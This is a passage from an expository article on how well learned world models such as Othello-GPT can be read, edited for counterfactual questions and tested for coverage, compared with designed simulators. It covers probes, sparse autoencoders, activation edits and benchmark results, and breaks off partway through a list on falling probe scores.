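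To find out, researchers have examined individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each compute one number. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence for narrow rules. One neuron it describes follows a rule like this: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is often correct, because a disc on A4 may have captured the discs beside it. But the rule doesn't depend on their colours. If the disc on B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move captures nothing in that row, and other neurons have to correct the mistake.

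In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended this work to whole layers. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing neurons that followed such rules with their trees left the network's legal-move predictions mostly intact, whereas removing those neurons seriously damaged the predictions.

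The finding that neurons are "rule-based" largely agrees with the finding of a bag of heuristics, although the term suggests otherwise. A typical rule in Singh and colleagues' paper checks whether one square is empty, the next one on a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". It detects one capture, in one direction, from one square, so it covers only one case of the game's general rule.

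The narrow rules also don't explain everything. Singh and colleagues picked one capture pattern for each of the 60 playable squares and switched off the neurons that responded to it. When that pattern made a move legal, the network's probability for the move fell by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern made it legal. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when a different pattern made the move legal. The network could usually still predict the move without these neurons, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention that other research has found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Their trees are also limited to four tests in a row, so they may miss a capture that depends on five or more squares.

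A set of narrow rules could even cover every case in a game as small as Othello. The board allows 960 possible captures, counting each combination of a playable square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. A single layer of Othello-GPT has more than twice as many neurons, so in principle a network could have a separate detector for every capture and never make a mistake. No comparable list exists for a warehouse, where people and robots can be anywhere and move at any speed, so narrow rules would leave gaps.

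It also helps explain why a probe can read the board out of very small networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. A network that shallow must estimate the board by combining information about all the moves at once.

On present evidence, Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, and many local rules together produce most of its behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz expect language models to have a similar mixture of compact general mechanisms and shallow shortcuts. A programmer can inspect one loop in a simulator and know how it treats every square. To get the same assurance about Othello-GPT, someone would have to check each local rule and how the rules interact, or test the network on unusual inputs.

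### Variables that nobody asked for

A probe can find only what its designer built it to find. If Othello-GPT also tracks something besides the 64 squares, such as which lines are close to a capture, the board probes won't reveal it. A probe for people in warehouse aisles can't detect a ladder, even if the robot's network represents ladders clearly.

Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for variables without choosing them first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

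$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i$ is the strength of that direction in the current input. Training rewards rebuilding $x$ accurately while keeping most of the $f_i$ at or near zero. This is meant to make each direction correspond to one thing a person can recognise. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the autoencoders had 8,192 directions for Othello-GPT's 512 activations, and around 200 were active at once.

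Othello is a good test of this hope because we already know what the autoencoder should find. In 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board features. Later designs have done better. Cao and colleagues tested eight of them. They gave a direction a label, such as "D4 is mine", if the label was true at least 95% of the time when the direction was active, then rebuilt each board from the labels of the active directions. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of the resulting labels that are correct with the share of true labels recovered, and is 1 for a perfect result. The eight designs scored between 0.464 and 0.938.

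All eight were applied to the same layer of the same network, so the range reflects differences between the tools. A researcher with the weakest one might have concluded that Othello-GPT barely represents the board. So a missing feature is no better evidence that the network doesn't represent something than a failed probe is.

A check similar to Garg's floor makes high scores more meaningful. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the first layer of a chess network, where linear probes find very little information about the board. It scored only 0.01, so the method doesn't give high scores when there is little board information to find. A linear probe on the chess network scored 0.98, even without credit for blank squares and the starting position, so a probe is still the better tool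 when researchers already know which variable they want.

Autoencoders can suggest variables that nobody had listed in advance. Researchers used them to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries and wormholes. But an autoencoder returns features as numbered directions, without names. In the Othello tests, a program that tracks the true board supplies the names. Most networks have no such program, so people have to infer each feature's meaning from examples of when it is active.

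## Can each model answer "what if" questions?

To answer a "what if" question with a designed simulator, a user copies the current state, changes one variable in the copy and runs both versions forward. If nothing else differs between the runs, any difference in the results is due to the change.

The Othello opening in which Black plays C4 and White answers with C3 makes a small test case. White now holds C3, D4 and E5, Black holds C4, E4 and D5, and it is Black's turn. Suppose a user asks what would follow if the disc on D4 were black. The program changes that one entry and calls `get_legal_actions` on both boards:

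| Board | Colour of D4 | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | White | C2, D3, E6, F5 |
| Edited | Black | B2, C2, E6, F5, F6 |

D3 is no longer legal because the only disc it would have trapped was the white one on D4. B2 and F6 become legal because each now has a white disc between it and the black disc on D4.

The user can keep playing from the edited board. If Black plays B2, `apply_action` flips C3 and leaves White with one disc, on E5. White can then take the corner at A1 and flip three discs. The program accepts the edited board like any other, even though no real game could reach it, since each player always has three discs after two legal moves.

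### Working out the hidden state

The computer scientist Judea Pearl answers a counterfactual question in three steps: infer the hidden state from what was observed (abduction), change the variable in question (action), and use the model to predict what follows (prediction).

Abduction takes no work in the Othello example because the program stores the whole state. The same is true for any event inside a simulator that logs its state. For a real accident, abduction can be the hardest part.

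Suppose the warehouse robot was travelling at 2 metres per second when it began to brake, 1.5 metres from a trolley, and it hit the trolley. An investigator wants to know whether braking half a second earlier, 2.5 metres from the trolley, would have prevented the collision. The robot is supposed to slow by 1 metre per second every second, so it should need 2 metres to stop. A simulator that uses this default braking rate will therefore show the robot stopping in time.

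But the brakes may have been worn. If the robot hit the trolley at speed $u$, its actual deceleration was

$$a = \frac{2^2 - u^2}{2 \times 1.5}$$

If the robot hit the trolley at 1 metre per second, then $a = 1$, so the brakes were working as specified and earlier braking would have prevented the collision. If it hit at 1.5 metres per second, then $a \approx 0.58$, so the robot needed about 3.4 metres to stop and would have hit the trolley anyway. If nobody recorded the impact speed, the evidence fits both answers.

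Even the impact speed may not be enough. A wet patch covering the last 1.5 metres could have weakened the braking as much as worn brakes would. If the robot had braked earlier, it would still have hit the trolley at about 1 metre per second with worn brakes, but with a wet patch it would have braked normally for the first metre and hit the trolley at about half that speed. The simulator can calculate both cases, but someone has to find out which one happened.

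People's intentions are harder to recover than the condition of a brake. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a model that goes through all three steps for simulated pedestrians. It uses a pedestrian's past walks to estimate which kinds of place they like and which of 24 places they believe are open. A user can change either estimate, and the model then predicts a new destination. Changing the preferences moved the predictions towards places of the newly preferred kind. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the effect was more complicated.

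Doering and colleagues point out that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. They could train and check the first step because their simulator also recorded each pedestrian's beliefs and desires, which data on real people's movements doesn't include.

### When the simulation involves chance

Othello's rules involve no randomness, but many simulators draw random numbers for things like equipment failures or the weather. This makes it harder to keep everything except the edit the same.

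Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, dealt with this problem in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Between 3 and 10 computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. The researchers generated 475 such worlds, saved the games along the way and ran four branches from each suitable save:

| Branch | Change to the saved game | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
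| Control | None | Gives the baseline |
| Recheck | None | Tests whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Edit | For example, raise a civilisation's aggression by 90 points | Produces the effect |
| Placebo | Raise its aggression by 3 points | Reveals how much an edit disturbs the game even when it should hardly matter |

The other edits include adding money, destroying a city, revealing the map and making disasters more frequent. Li, Yu and colleagues compared each edited branch with the control rather than the original game, because reloading a save itself disturbs the game. For example, it makes the computer players reconsider their form of government.

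They warn that an edit can also change how the game uses its random numbers. A simulator usually takes these from a fixed sequence. Suppose the next two are 0.31 and 0.88, and the game uses the first for a battle and the second to decide whether a flood occurs. If an edit causes an extra battle, that battle uses 0.88 and the flood depends on the next number. A city might then flood in only one branch, although the edit had nothing to do with flooding.

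The placebo branches give some idea of the size of this problem. About 56% of the quantities compared were exactly the same in the placebo and control branches. The average difference was 0.116 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.259 when the researchers restarted games with new random numbers. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of quantities. Still, a single pair of runs from a simulator with random events can give a misleading answer.

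A user can reduce the problem by running each version many times with different random numbers and comparing the averages, but this only shows what the edit usually does. To show what would have happened in one particular game with the same luck, the simulator has to tie each random number to a specific event, so that an extra battle can't use up the number meant for a flood. Its makers can set this up because they control the code.

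### Asking a language model in words

The same branches can serve as an answer key for language models. Li, Yu and colleagues gave eleven models a written history of each game, described an edit and asked for forecasts with and without it. The difference between a model's two forecasts is its predicted effect, $\hat d$. The difference between the edited and control branches is the measured effect, $d$. Their score for the size of effects is

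$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If the measured effect is 60 and the prediction is 150, the score is −0.5.

In the main setting, where the models received reports on all the civilisations, they predicted the direction of the effect correctly 43–65% of the time. Ten of the eleven beat the 50% expected from guessing. Li, Yu and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew exactly how the game worked would be right only about 71% of the time, because random differences between branches hide many small effects.

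The models did much worse on the size of effects. All eleven scored below zero, from −0.65 to −0.08 (Claude Opus 5). Always predicting no effect would have been more accurate, with a score of 0, so randomness can't explain the negative scores. The models predicted too large an effect when told about a change, and most predicted roughly as large an effect for placebos as for real edits.

One of the eleven, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better with a manual on the game and calculation tools. It got 76% of directions right (so the 71% estimate is probably a little low) and scored +0.13 for size. In a smaller experiment, Sol's predictions of effects improved most when it wrote its own simulator of the game and ran it 50 times. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 out of 100 overall on a sample of the benchmark, which also tests ordinary forecasting. That was higher than any of the eleven scored without the manual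 and tools, but well below the 51.2 that Sol reached with them.

### Editing a network's activations

With a read-out, an experimenter can also ask a "what if" question by changing the activations to represent a different state and seeing how the network's output changes. This method doesn't rely on the network's ability to describe consequences in words.

Take the same Othello position. The experimenter enters the moves C4 and C3 into Othello-GPT, and a linear probe labels D4 "yours", because the disc is white and Black is to move. To turn it black, the experimenter adds the probe's direction for "D4 is mine" to the activations:

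$$h_l \rightarrow h_l + \gamma\, w_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of 512 activations at layer $l$, $w_l$ is the list of the probe's 512 weights for this label, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. Chawla and colleagues used $\gamma = 5$.

The probe's score for "mine" is bound to rise, because

$$w_l \cdot (h_l + \gamma w_l) = w_l \cdot h_l + \gamma \lVert w_l \rVert^2$$

A new label from the probe is therefore no evidence that the edit worked. The edit worked if the network's predicted moves change to B2, C2, E6, F5 and F6, the moves the simulator listed for the edited board.

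To score an edit, Nanda and colleagues took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Suppose the edit to D4 had no effect. The network's top five would contain C2, D3, E6 and F5, plus a fifth move that is illegal on the original board. If the fifth was A1, the score would be four errors, because D3 and A1 are illegal on the edited board and B2 and F6 are missing.

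Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors was:

| Change to the board | No edit | Nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The nonlinear method comes from Li, Hopkins and colleagues. Their two-layer probe doesn't provide a single direction to add, so they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the board they wanted.

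Under this scoring, each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 means that at least about 95% of the linear edits that flipped a disc gave exactly the right set of moves. The method also works on boards that no legal game could produce. Such a board has no list of moves to enter, so editing the activations is the only way to test the network on it.

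The edits still work late in the game, leaving only 0.11 errors on average. This is a little surprising, because Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, Othello-GPT often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board first becomes readable. It presumably has some shortcuts that don't need every disc, but since the edits work, it must still be using the board.

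### What makes an edit a counterfactual answer?

An edit answers a "what if" question only if it meets three conditions. It must change the variable the user asked about by the amount requested. It must leave the rest of the state as it was at that moment. And the model's later predictions must match what would really follow, including any effects on other variables. In the Othello program, the first two conditions hold automatically because D4 is one entry in an array, but in a network all three need testing.

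The move predictions are good evidence that the Othello edits change the right disc. They are also some evidence that the other discs stay the same, since unintended changes elsewhere on the board would usually make some predicted moves wrong. But a disc that doesn't affect any legal move at that point could change colour without affecting the predictions.

There is much less evidence about later consequences, because these experiments score only the next move. Suppose Black plays B2 on the edited board. To continue, the experimenter has to add B2 to the list of moves and run the network again, but that list describes a game in which D4 is white and B2 is illegal. The edit might carry over, or it might fade, in which case the experimenter would have to repeat it after every move. The simulator doesn't have this problem, and had already found White's reply at A1.

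The low error rates also depend on editing several layers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues explain that a change at one layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on activations that still represent the original board. They therefore edited the activations for the latest move at one layer, then repeated the edit after each later layer, since each one partly undid the change. Nanda and colleagues added their direction at every layer. Chawla and colleagues did the same, but caution that editing all eight layers at once may be excessive.

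One objection to calling the result a counterfactual is that the Othello edits change only part of the network's state. In a simulator, the past affects the future only through the current state, so no information about the original past can bypass a user's change to that state. The comparable state in a network is one layer's activations for all the moves in the list, because everything the later layers compute depends on them. The Othello edits change the activations for only the latest move, at one layer after another, so information about the original board can still reach later layers through the activations for earlier moves.

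Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original experiment, raise this objection themselves. They say the conflict is only apparent. Editing a single layer still has an effect, though a weaker one, and they suggest thinking of the full procedure as a combination of edits at several cuts. They compare a network's activations to scratch paper that several layers read from while gradually writing down the board. Someone may also find a way to get an equally strong effect by editing all the moves at one layer.

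This argument reasonably supports the claim that Othello-GPT uses its board, but it is less convincing as evidence that the network computed the consequences of the change. An edit after the last layer feeds straight into the scores for the next move, so the network has no computation left to do. The more layers an experimenter edits, the harder it is to tell how much of the answer came from the network.

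### Readable variables that don't respond

Researchers have also found variables that a probe can read but an edit at the same place can't control. For example, a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer Othello-GPT, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that this network did not use the board to choose its moves, about 95% of which were legal. Editing its board would therefore reveal nothing about what follows on a different board. A four-layer version did use its board, much as the full network does.

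A language model can also store the same information in several places. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), experimenters gave a 28-layer model a few worked examples of a simple task, such as putting text in capitals, and then a new input to do the same to. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activations at the last word of the examples. But replacing the activations at that position with ones from a different task never made the model switch tasks, whichever layer the experimenters chose. The model also still got every answer right when they erased the activations at that position in a middle layer.

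Replacing the activations across all the examples made the model switch tasks up to 96% of the time. Replacing only those for the example outputs worked almost as well, at 94%, while replacing those for the inputs had no effect. So the model did use information about the task, but the probe had accurately read that information at a place where changing it made no difference.

Editing more directions doesn't always help. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would bypass its written reasoning, correct itself or carry an error through to its answer. Adding the probe's direction for carrying errors through, at strengths from −10 to +10, had only weak and unreliable effects. Even strong edits using up to eight directions together only partly changed how often the model carried errors through, and they hardly affected bypassing.

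These language-model experiments are about tasks and habits of reasoning, not a represented state of the world, so they don't show that an edit to, say, a robot's representation of an aisle would fail. But they mean that a probe's accuracy isn't a reason to expect the edit to work, so anyone relying on edits has to test them separately.

### One edit followed by twelve unaided steps

The experiments on Othello-GPT leave open whether a network can carry an edited state forward by itself. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this directly in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a network better suited to the task.

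Their network is a learned simulator of two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. A designed simulator generated all the training data. Its state is eight numbers, the horizontal and vertical position and velocity of each disc. The network receives slightly noisy measurements of these numbers for a few steps and then has to predict the later steps without them. It is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a hidden state, in this case 192 numbers, and updates it at every step. Once the measurements stop, the network's predictions depend only on this hidden state, so information can't bypass an edit to it as it could with the Othello edits.

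Liu and Chen wanted to change one component of one disc's velocity by editing the hidden state. They first gave the network measurements that already included the change, to check that it could predict the altered motion at all. It could. They then built the edit as follows:

1. For 1,024 pairs of runs, they recorded the hidden state with and without the change in velocity and subtracted one from the other.
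2. From these differences, they extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the variation.
3. They fitted a simple formula that takes the current positions and velocities and the requested change, and returns the amount of each direction to add.

The edit is then

$$z^* = z + Uc$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, the columns of $U$ are the chosen directions, and $c$ contains the amounts. Liu and Chen applied it once and let the network run for twelve steps with no further measurements or corrections. They compared the resulting motion with that of the designed simulator after the same change.

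One or two directions were not enough. Four was the smallest number that worked, which is why they describe the edit as having rank 4. They then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained networks, fitting the directions and the formula afresh for each one. There were two tests, and the figures are the share of cases that met all the criteria:

| Network | No collision within twelve steps | A collision, with the edit changing the later motion | Passed both tests |
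|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 91% | Yes |
| Second | 100% | 92% | Yes |
| Third | 71% | 97% | No |

Two of the three tests met the standard that Liu and Chen had set in advance. The collision test is the more interesting one because changing one disc's velocity should change when or how it hits the other disc, and the network had to compute the result.

The control experiments support the claim that the edit has a specific target. Leaving the hidden state alone, adding a random change of the same size, editing the wrong disc and editing at the wrong time all failed to produce the intended motion. An edit fitted at time step 7 also worked without adjustment at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. Liu and Chen had fitted the edit only to changes in one component of velocity, but it could also change both components of the same disc's velocity together. It succeeded in 90% of those cases, compared with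 97% when the network received the changed measurements directly.

Liu and Chen describe the four directions as an entry point. A user can request a change in velocity through them, but can't follow the consequences by watching the four values along them. After a single step, only about 2% of the edit's effect remained within the four directions, by a measure that Liu and Chen fitted to the network's behaviour, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. The directions do not correspond to the four velocity components, and they don't form a small simulator inside the larger one.

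The position edits failed the controls. Liu and Chen moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units, in an arena where a disc's centre can travel 9.5 units from side to side. The predicted motion was accurate enough to pass the basic test in all three networks, but it also passed when they made no edit and when they added a random change of the same size. The edit also did not show the required difference from one aimed at the wrong disc. Liu and Chen note that the hidden state may still contain the positions and that some other edit might change them correctly.

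Even the positive result comes from a favourable case. Unlike Othello-GPT and most of the networks inside AI agents, this network can run forward from any hidden state. The arena is also tiny compared with a warehouse. It has two objects, no randomness in their motion and no actions to choose. The changes in velocity were small, at most 0.264 units per unit of time. The user also has to supply the true positions and velocities to calculate an edit.

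The training was also favourable, because half of the network's training runs were counterfactual. Each of these had the same history as an ordinary run until one velocity changed. The designed simulator generated these runs, so anyone able to produce them could also have used it to answer "what if" questions directly.

Liu and Chen also trained another group of networks on ordinary runs alone. Given measurements with both components of a disc's velocity changed, these networks predicted the motion well enough in 88% of cases, compared with 96% for the networks trained on counterfactual runs. They evidently learned a good deal about altered motion without seeing examples of it. Liu and Chen did not try the four-direction edit on this group, so it is unclear how much the edit's success depends on the counterfactual training.

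## For which situations is each model known to work?

"Coverage" can mean the variables a model represents, the combinations of values that can occur, or the combinations that someone has tested. Suppose a warehouse simulator stores the position and speed of every person and robot but has no variable for a wet floor. Tests on dry floors would provide no evidence about wet ones, however many the simulator passed. The Othello program has a variable for everything that matters in the game, and its 64 squares and turn marker can take about 7 × 10³⁰ combinations of values. Some of these never occur in play, such as a board with an empty centre square, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

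### What a declared set of states allows

A simulator's designers write down its variables, which determine the states it can represent. If there are few enough states, a program can check them all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. At most one street leaves an intersection in each of eight compass directions, so there are 36,640 pairs of an intersection and a direction. A program can look up where each pair leads and compare the answer with the city's records. If the state also includes a destination, there are about 21 million states, which an ordinary computer can still go through.

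For a larger set, one calculation can sometimes cover a whole range of states. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second every second. The stopping distance $v^2/2a$ rises with speed and falls with stronger braking, so the worst case combines the highest speed with the weakest brakes:

$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 0.8} = 2.5 \text{ metres}$$

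This covers all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and braking in the range. It works because the formula is simple. In a simulator with many interacting parts, however, the worst case may lie in the middle of the range, where it is much harder to find.

Otherwise, testers have to sample. If a model fails in a share $p$ of situations, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is

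$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The warehouse company therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

The claim holds only for the distribution that the company sampled. Suppose the tests come from ordinary working days, when someone is running in 1 of every 10,000 situations, and the model fails whenever someone runs. The chance that 3,000 tests include no runner is 74%, so the model would probably pass. The bound would still be correct for ordinary days, but during an evacuation, when everybody runs, the model would fail constantly. With a simulator, the company can set up another 3,000 situations that all include a runner, because running is a high value of a declared variable.

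### Scenario testing for automated vehicles

Nobody can list every state of a public road, so makers of automated vehicles first declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as motorways in daylight. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to test a vehicle against its domain using a method that a United Nations working party is developing. The method combines simulation, test tracks and public roads with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release.

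The tests come from scenarios, which describe the road and the traffic in a particular situation, such as another car cutting in. Organisations collect scenarios from accident records, everyday driving and expert knowledge, and store them in databases. Different manufacturers can use the same database because the scenarios don't refer to the vehicle's technology. Testers select the scenarios that belong to the declared domain, turn them into specific tests and decide which to run in simulation. The tests should include common situations as well as difficult ones, because the aim is to learn how the vehicle performs across the whole domain.

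Recordings of everyday driving also show how often each scenario occurs. Testers can use this to estimate the overall risk:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i e_i \, p_i \, c_i$$

Here $e_i$ is how often scenario $i$ occurs, $p_i$ is the probability of a crash when it does, and $c_i$ is the severity of that crash. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens once every 10,000 kilometres and the vehicle crashes in 1 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins. Cut-ins then cause one crash every 10 million kilometres. In a city where cut-ins are ten times as common but otherwise similar, the testers can multiply this crash rate by ten without running the simulations again.

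Even a dangerous scenario adds nothing to this sum if nobody has recorded it. Op den Camp and de Gelder say the two main difficulties are finding scenarios that represent the domain and knowing when there are enough of them, including rare ones. A European project has linked separate databases so that users can search them together, and in 2025 its successor was still developing ways to measure how well a selection of scenarios covers a domain. A declared domain gives people something to measure coverage against, but it doesn't guarantee that the coverage is good.

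### Why a read-out has no declared domain

The situations in which a read-out works depend on the examples used to train the network and the examples used to train the probe. Neither set of examples comes with a list of those situations.

A probe's training examples may not cover every situation. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on more than two million computer-generated poker hands. A two-layer probe could then identify the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy. But the data contained too few straights and flushes to train a probe to recognise them, so the probe would give a flush some other rank. A poker program ranks a flush correctly even if one has never come up.

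The limits of the network's own training are harder to detect, because a probe still returns a label when the network is given inputs unlike its training data. One way to look for these limits is to examine the network's behaviour over many moves.

### Vafa and colleagues' tests

Vafa and colleagues first showed that a program can score well on the usual test, which checks whether a network's next move is legal, without tracking the board. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

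Their alternative uses an idea behind the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, and the description contains no redundant states, some continuation is possible after one history but not the other. In the tall Connect Four game, that continuation may be hundreds of moves long, so a test of only the next move would miss the difference.

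This gives two tests that don't require access to the network's activations:

- **Compression.** The experimenter takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one intersection with the same destination. They sample 30 continuations that the network considers plausible after the first history, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1%. The network passes if all of them are also plausible after the second.
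- **Distinction.** The experimenter takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the continuations that separate them under the true rules with those that separate them according to the network. Recall is the share of the true differences that the network recognises, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

For the street experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for trips through Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varying traffic, and a third from random walks. They also tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games.

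To test whether the scores mattered in practice, they introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. The last column gives the share of journeys or games that remained valid when that probability was 10%.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
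|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello championships | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Without detours, all five networks produced valid results at least 96% of the time. The street networks' next turns were legal almost 100% of the time, and linear probes decoded the current intersection with 91–99% accuracy. Those results do not show how badly the networks trained on shortest routes perform after a few detours. The random-walk network did much better with detours, but when they replaced 75% of its moves, only 74% of its journeys were valid. This fell to 51% when each detour was the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

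The differences between the networks reflect their training data. Good Othello players avoid bad moves and efficient drivers avoid detours, so a network trained on their games or routes learns from a narrow set of histories. A simulator doesn't have this problem because it computes the next state from the current state alone, whatever history led there.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's journeys. It had streets at impossible angles and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct journeys, with random errors added at the network's error rate, looked much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's underlying map was incoherent.

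Their third experiment tested eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on a puzzle about seating three people. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often judged the same new clue possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The largest Qwen 1.5 model had the best compression score, 0.53.

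### Did the street network have a bad map?

Some of the street network's weakness came from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary network trained this way scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its journeys were valid when random detours replaced 75% of its moves. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

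Training the network to predict several moves at once also raised the detour figure to 95% but left compression at 0.64, so a network can become better at handling detours without improving on the compression test. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) did find better compression from this kind of training, though it tested detours at only 1% of steps.

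In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the original random-walk network and found an accurate map. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy each, and the network used this information. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at another intersection next to its destination, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of a set of test scenes. Without the edit, it chose that turn in none of them.

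They attribute the failures to the network losing track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to stand out, but when it weakens, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at its true position. This happened mostly in states at least 60 moves into a journey and at least 20 moves from the destination. Such states make up 0.1% of states in training-like journeys but 5.4% in the journeys Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map.

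A random sample of 3,000 training-like states would include only about three of these, so an ordinary test could easily miss the problem. The probe's average accuracy wouldn't reveal it either. It was still 99% on the journeys behind the distorted map, even though 8.5% of those journeys contained an illegal move. Someone who looked only at a street map would have no reason to test for this, because the streets leaving an intersection don't depend on how long the taxi has been driving.

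Beckmann and colleagues also challenge the usual reading of the compression test, that a low score means the network's map is wrong. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network represented its position correctly at the end of both routes. The failures came later, during long or unusual continuations. When they strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and illegal moves became less common. So although a low score is good evidence that the network will be unreliable somewhere, it is weak evidence that its map is wrong.

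This defence applies to the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard in the network trained on shortest routes, so the original verdict is much more plausible for that network.

### New tasks as a test of range

A network may also work well on its original task but fail on another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, even in new systems. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. They got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct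 law every time.

They ran a similar test on Othello by giving every board a random label of 0 or 1 and training networks further on a few examples. A network that generalises from the board should give the same answer for any two histories that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the same type of network as Othello-GPT) scored 0.70 after learning to predict moves, no better than the 0.71 of one without that training. Networks trained to predict moves tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

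These results concern what a network learns when it is trained on a new task, so they don't contradict the evidence that Othello-GPT uses a board to choose moves. But they show that a good read-out on the original task doesn't guarantee that the network will use the same model on a new one. The simulator that generated the orbits stores the masses and distances, so calculating the force takes one more line of code and no further training.

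### What does a falling probe score mean?

Probe scores often fall when the data change, even if the network stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems reached an AUC of 0.63 on another set. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe that used activations measured relative to a set of reference examples reached 0.75.

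Some probes work better on new kinds of input. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when a language model attaches a fact in its input to the wrong person or thing. When the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information was new, the probe outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models tested, without retraining.

A fall in the score can have several causes:

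- **The data contain less information.** This explained the lower score in Garg's test with noisier scientific studies. The network's prediction error also rose at least twelvefold.
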